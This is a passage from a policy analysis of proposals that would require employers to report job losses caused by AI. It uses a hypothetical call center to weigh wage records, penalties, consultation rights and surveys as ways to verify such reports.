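Governments could check some of what employers report, because employers already send states a wage record for every employee each quarter. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, explains that the Census Bureau uses these records to link workers to employers, with a lag of four to six months. The call center's first job losses could show up in the data by September 2027, nine months before New York's report.

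The federal data include each employer's industry but not each worker's occupation. In our example, a researcher would see a company of nearly 2,000 employees shrink by about 5 percent, with no sign that the losses were all in one department. Beech notes that a growing number of states now also collect details such as job titles, hours and location. With job titles, a state could see the department's fall from 220 employees to 120, but not why those workers left. The 80 agency workers would appear in another company's records, or nowhere if they were independent contractors.

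Checking a company's headcount this way would be fairly cheap, since most of the system already exists. Employers would have to add a field to their payroll reports, and states would need to stop them from relabeling call center staff as "customer success associates".

#### Penalties and consultation

New York's bill sets a penalty for failing to report but none specifically for a false report. If inspectors rarely checked, a fine would have to be large to deter lying. Suppose hiding the call center plan saved the company $200,000 in bad publicity and lost staff, and inspectors caught one false report in 20. A company that cared only about money would lie unless the fine exceeded $4 million. Checking half of all reports would lower that amount to $400,000, if the checks caught every false report they examined.

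Penalties work much better for errors in headcounts than for errors in explanations, because an inspector can prove that a company had 147 call center employees rather than 200 but can hardly prove that a manager misjudged how much AI contributed. Heavy fines for wrong estimates would mostly encourage companies to give wide ranges and consult more lawyers.

A right to consultation lets someone question a vague report before the change is complete. It also costs the employer much more than paperwork. If each of the 180 jobs costs $50,000 a year, the company eventually saves $9 million a year, minus the cost of the software, so a two-month delay could cost it up to $1.5 million. The German and Canadian rules can give companies a reason to deny AI's role. Tying consultation to deployment, as France largely does, would avoid that. But few private workplaces in the United States have a union,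 so most would first need some kind of employee representation.

### Who would use the information

The call center's own staff have the most immediate use for this information. If they learned in May 2027 that AI was handling a tenth of the calls, some would start looking for other jobs while they were still being paid. The company wants 100 employees to leave but needs 120 to stay, and the best ones may find new jobs first. It might have to offer bonuses to keep them, which gives it another reason not to disclose the change.

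People who would have been hired lose out too, and they have no employer to warn them. Beech notes that people without recent work often don't qualify for unemployment benefits, so they may not appear in claims either. Published figures for each occupation would be more useful to them than a notice to staff. A fall in call center jobs at banks could go unnoticed in New York's planned totals, which would give one figure for the whole finance industry.

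State and local agencies would use the information mainly to organize rapid response, in which advisers explain benefits, job search help and training to people about to lose their jobs. Employers in California must state in their layoff notices whether they plan to arrange such services, and those that do must arrange them within 30 days.

There is less evidence for services such as rapid response and retraining than for notice itself. The US and Swedish studies of notice measured how soon people found work, but they didn't separate out the effect of these services. The Swedish workers seem to have gained mostly from their own searching, not from caseworkers. The services may still matter more to people whose whole occupation is shrinking, since searching harder for the same job won't help them much.

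Rapid response also assumes that a group of people will lose their jobs around a known date. At the call center, five or six employees resign in a typical month, and each may already have another job. Advisers would do better to offer training to the employees who remain. Governor Newsom's executive order also told California's employment department to write a guide for helping displaced workers in occupations exposed to AI. The guide's usefulness will depend on whether the department knows which employers to contact.

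Training would also have to expand quickly. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reviews six federal bills and questions whether the pilot programs, grants and tax credits they propose could grow fast enough if AI's effects came sooner or were worse than those of earlier technologies. Better reports would help officials decide where to put training places but wouldn't provide the money for them.

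### Surveys instead of reports

New York State Senator George Borrello, who voted against the reporting bill, argued that the labor department could simply run a survey if it wanted to know how AI affects jobs (Whittaker, 2026, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*). A survey is a serious alternative for collecting statistics. It can cover companies of every size, including those that don't use AI, which gives researchers a comparison group, and it needs only a sample of employers.

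In 2025 the Census Bureau started asking businesses whether they used generative AI and whether it was raising or lowering their employment, Legis1 reports. The company in our example could truthfully answer "yes" and "lowering" without revealing that it had cut its call center by 60 percent. Beech finds that federal surveys often ask yes-or-no questions about AI and don't connect the answers to what happened to the workers.

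In March 2026, several senators asked for the monthly survey of job openings to cover the occupations and wages of people who join or leave a company, and the number of hires and layoffs directly related to AI, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The questions about occupation are probably more valuable than those about AI, because employers can answer them from their records. But the survey covers only about 16,000 workplaces, so its figures for a single occupation in a single state would be unreliable.

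The government's main survey of occupations is larger, but it combines three years of data, so a sudden fall in call center jobs could take years to show clearly. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, recommended linking companies' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, and adding occupations to wage records (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Researchers could then compare call centers at companies that use AI with those at companies that don't, without asking employers why workers left.

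Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told National Law Review that New York should consider working with AI companies to get more timely information. An AI company might know that its agents handle 90,000 calls a month for one customer, but not necessarily whether that customer had cut or reassigned staff, or started answering calls that used to go unanswered.

### The case for and against a rule

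Supporters argue that employers have information nobody else can get and no reason to share it. Warner and Senator Josh Hawley made this argument for their federal bill in November 2025. Hawley cited projections that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years, and said the public needed an accurate picture, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2025). Those projections are highly uncertain, which is arguably a reason to collect data. Representative Sara Jacobs, who helped introduce a House version in June 2026, was more cautious. According to Giella, she said that nobody yet knows when or how much AI will change work, and that Congress needs the data to legislate well.

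The call center example supports their argument. The company knows how many calls its AI handles and how many vacancies it has left open, while existing public data would show little more than a slightly smaller payroll. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, the Warner–Hawley bill would make covered companies report positions left unfilled "substantially" due to AI. It could therefore capture these jobs, which a layoff notice would miss.

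Opponents reply that bad data can be worse than none. The Center for Data Innovation's *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion* (2025) argues that many AI tools take over parts of a job and free people for other work, so companies can't say which job losses AI caused. Frazier warns that adding up companies' estimates of these losses could lead lawmakers to "draw faulty conclusions". The center also objects to singling out AI, because companies that fail to adopt new technology may become uncompetitive and cut jobs too.

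These objections are strong against asking employers to state a cause, as both the New York and Warner–Hawley bills do, but much weaker against requiring them to count people and work by occupation. Opponents could fairly respond that requiring such counts amounts to a compulsory survey, and that a statistical agency could get reliable national figures from a sample of companies at a fraction of the cost.

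Whether that is enough depends on what the rule is for. Congress would learn from a good survey that call center employment was falling and that companies using AI were cutting fastest. But the 220 employees in our example wouldn't learn that their own employer had stopped replacing people who left, and the sample might not include their company. If lawmakers mainly want statistics, they should probably start with surveys and better wage records. If they want to warn workers, they need to require every employer to report and have someone check the reports.
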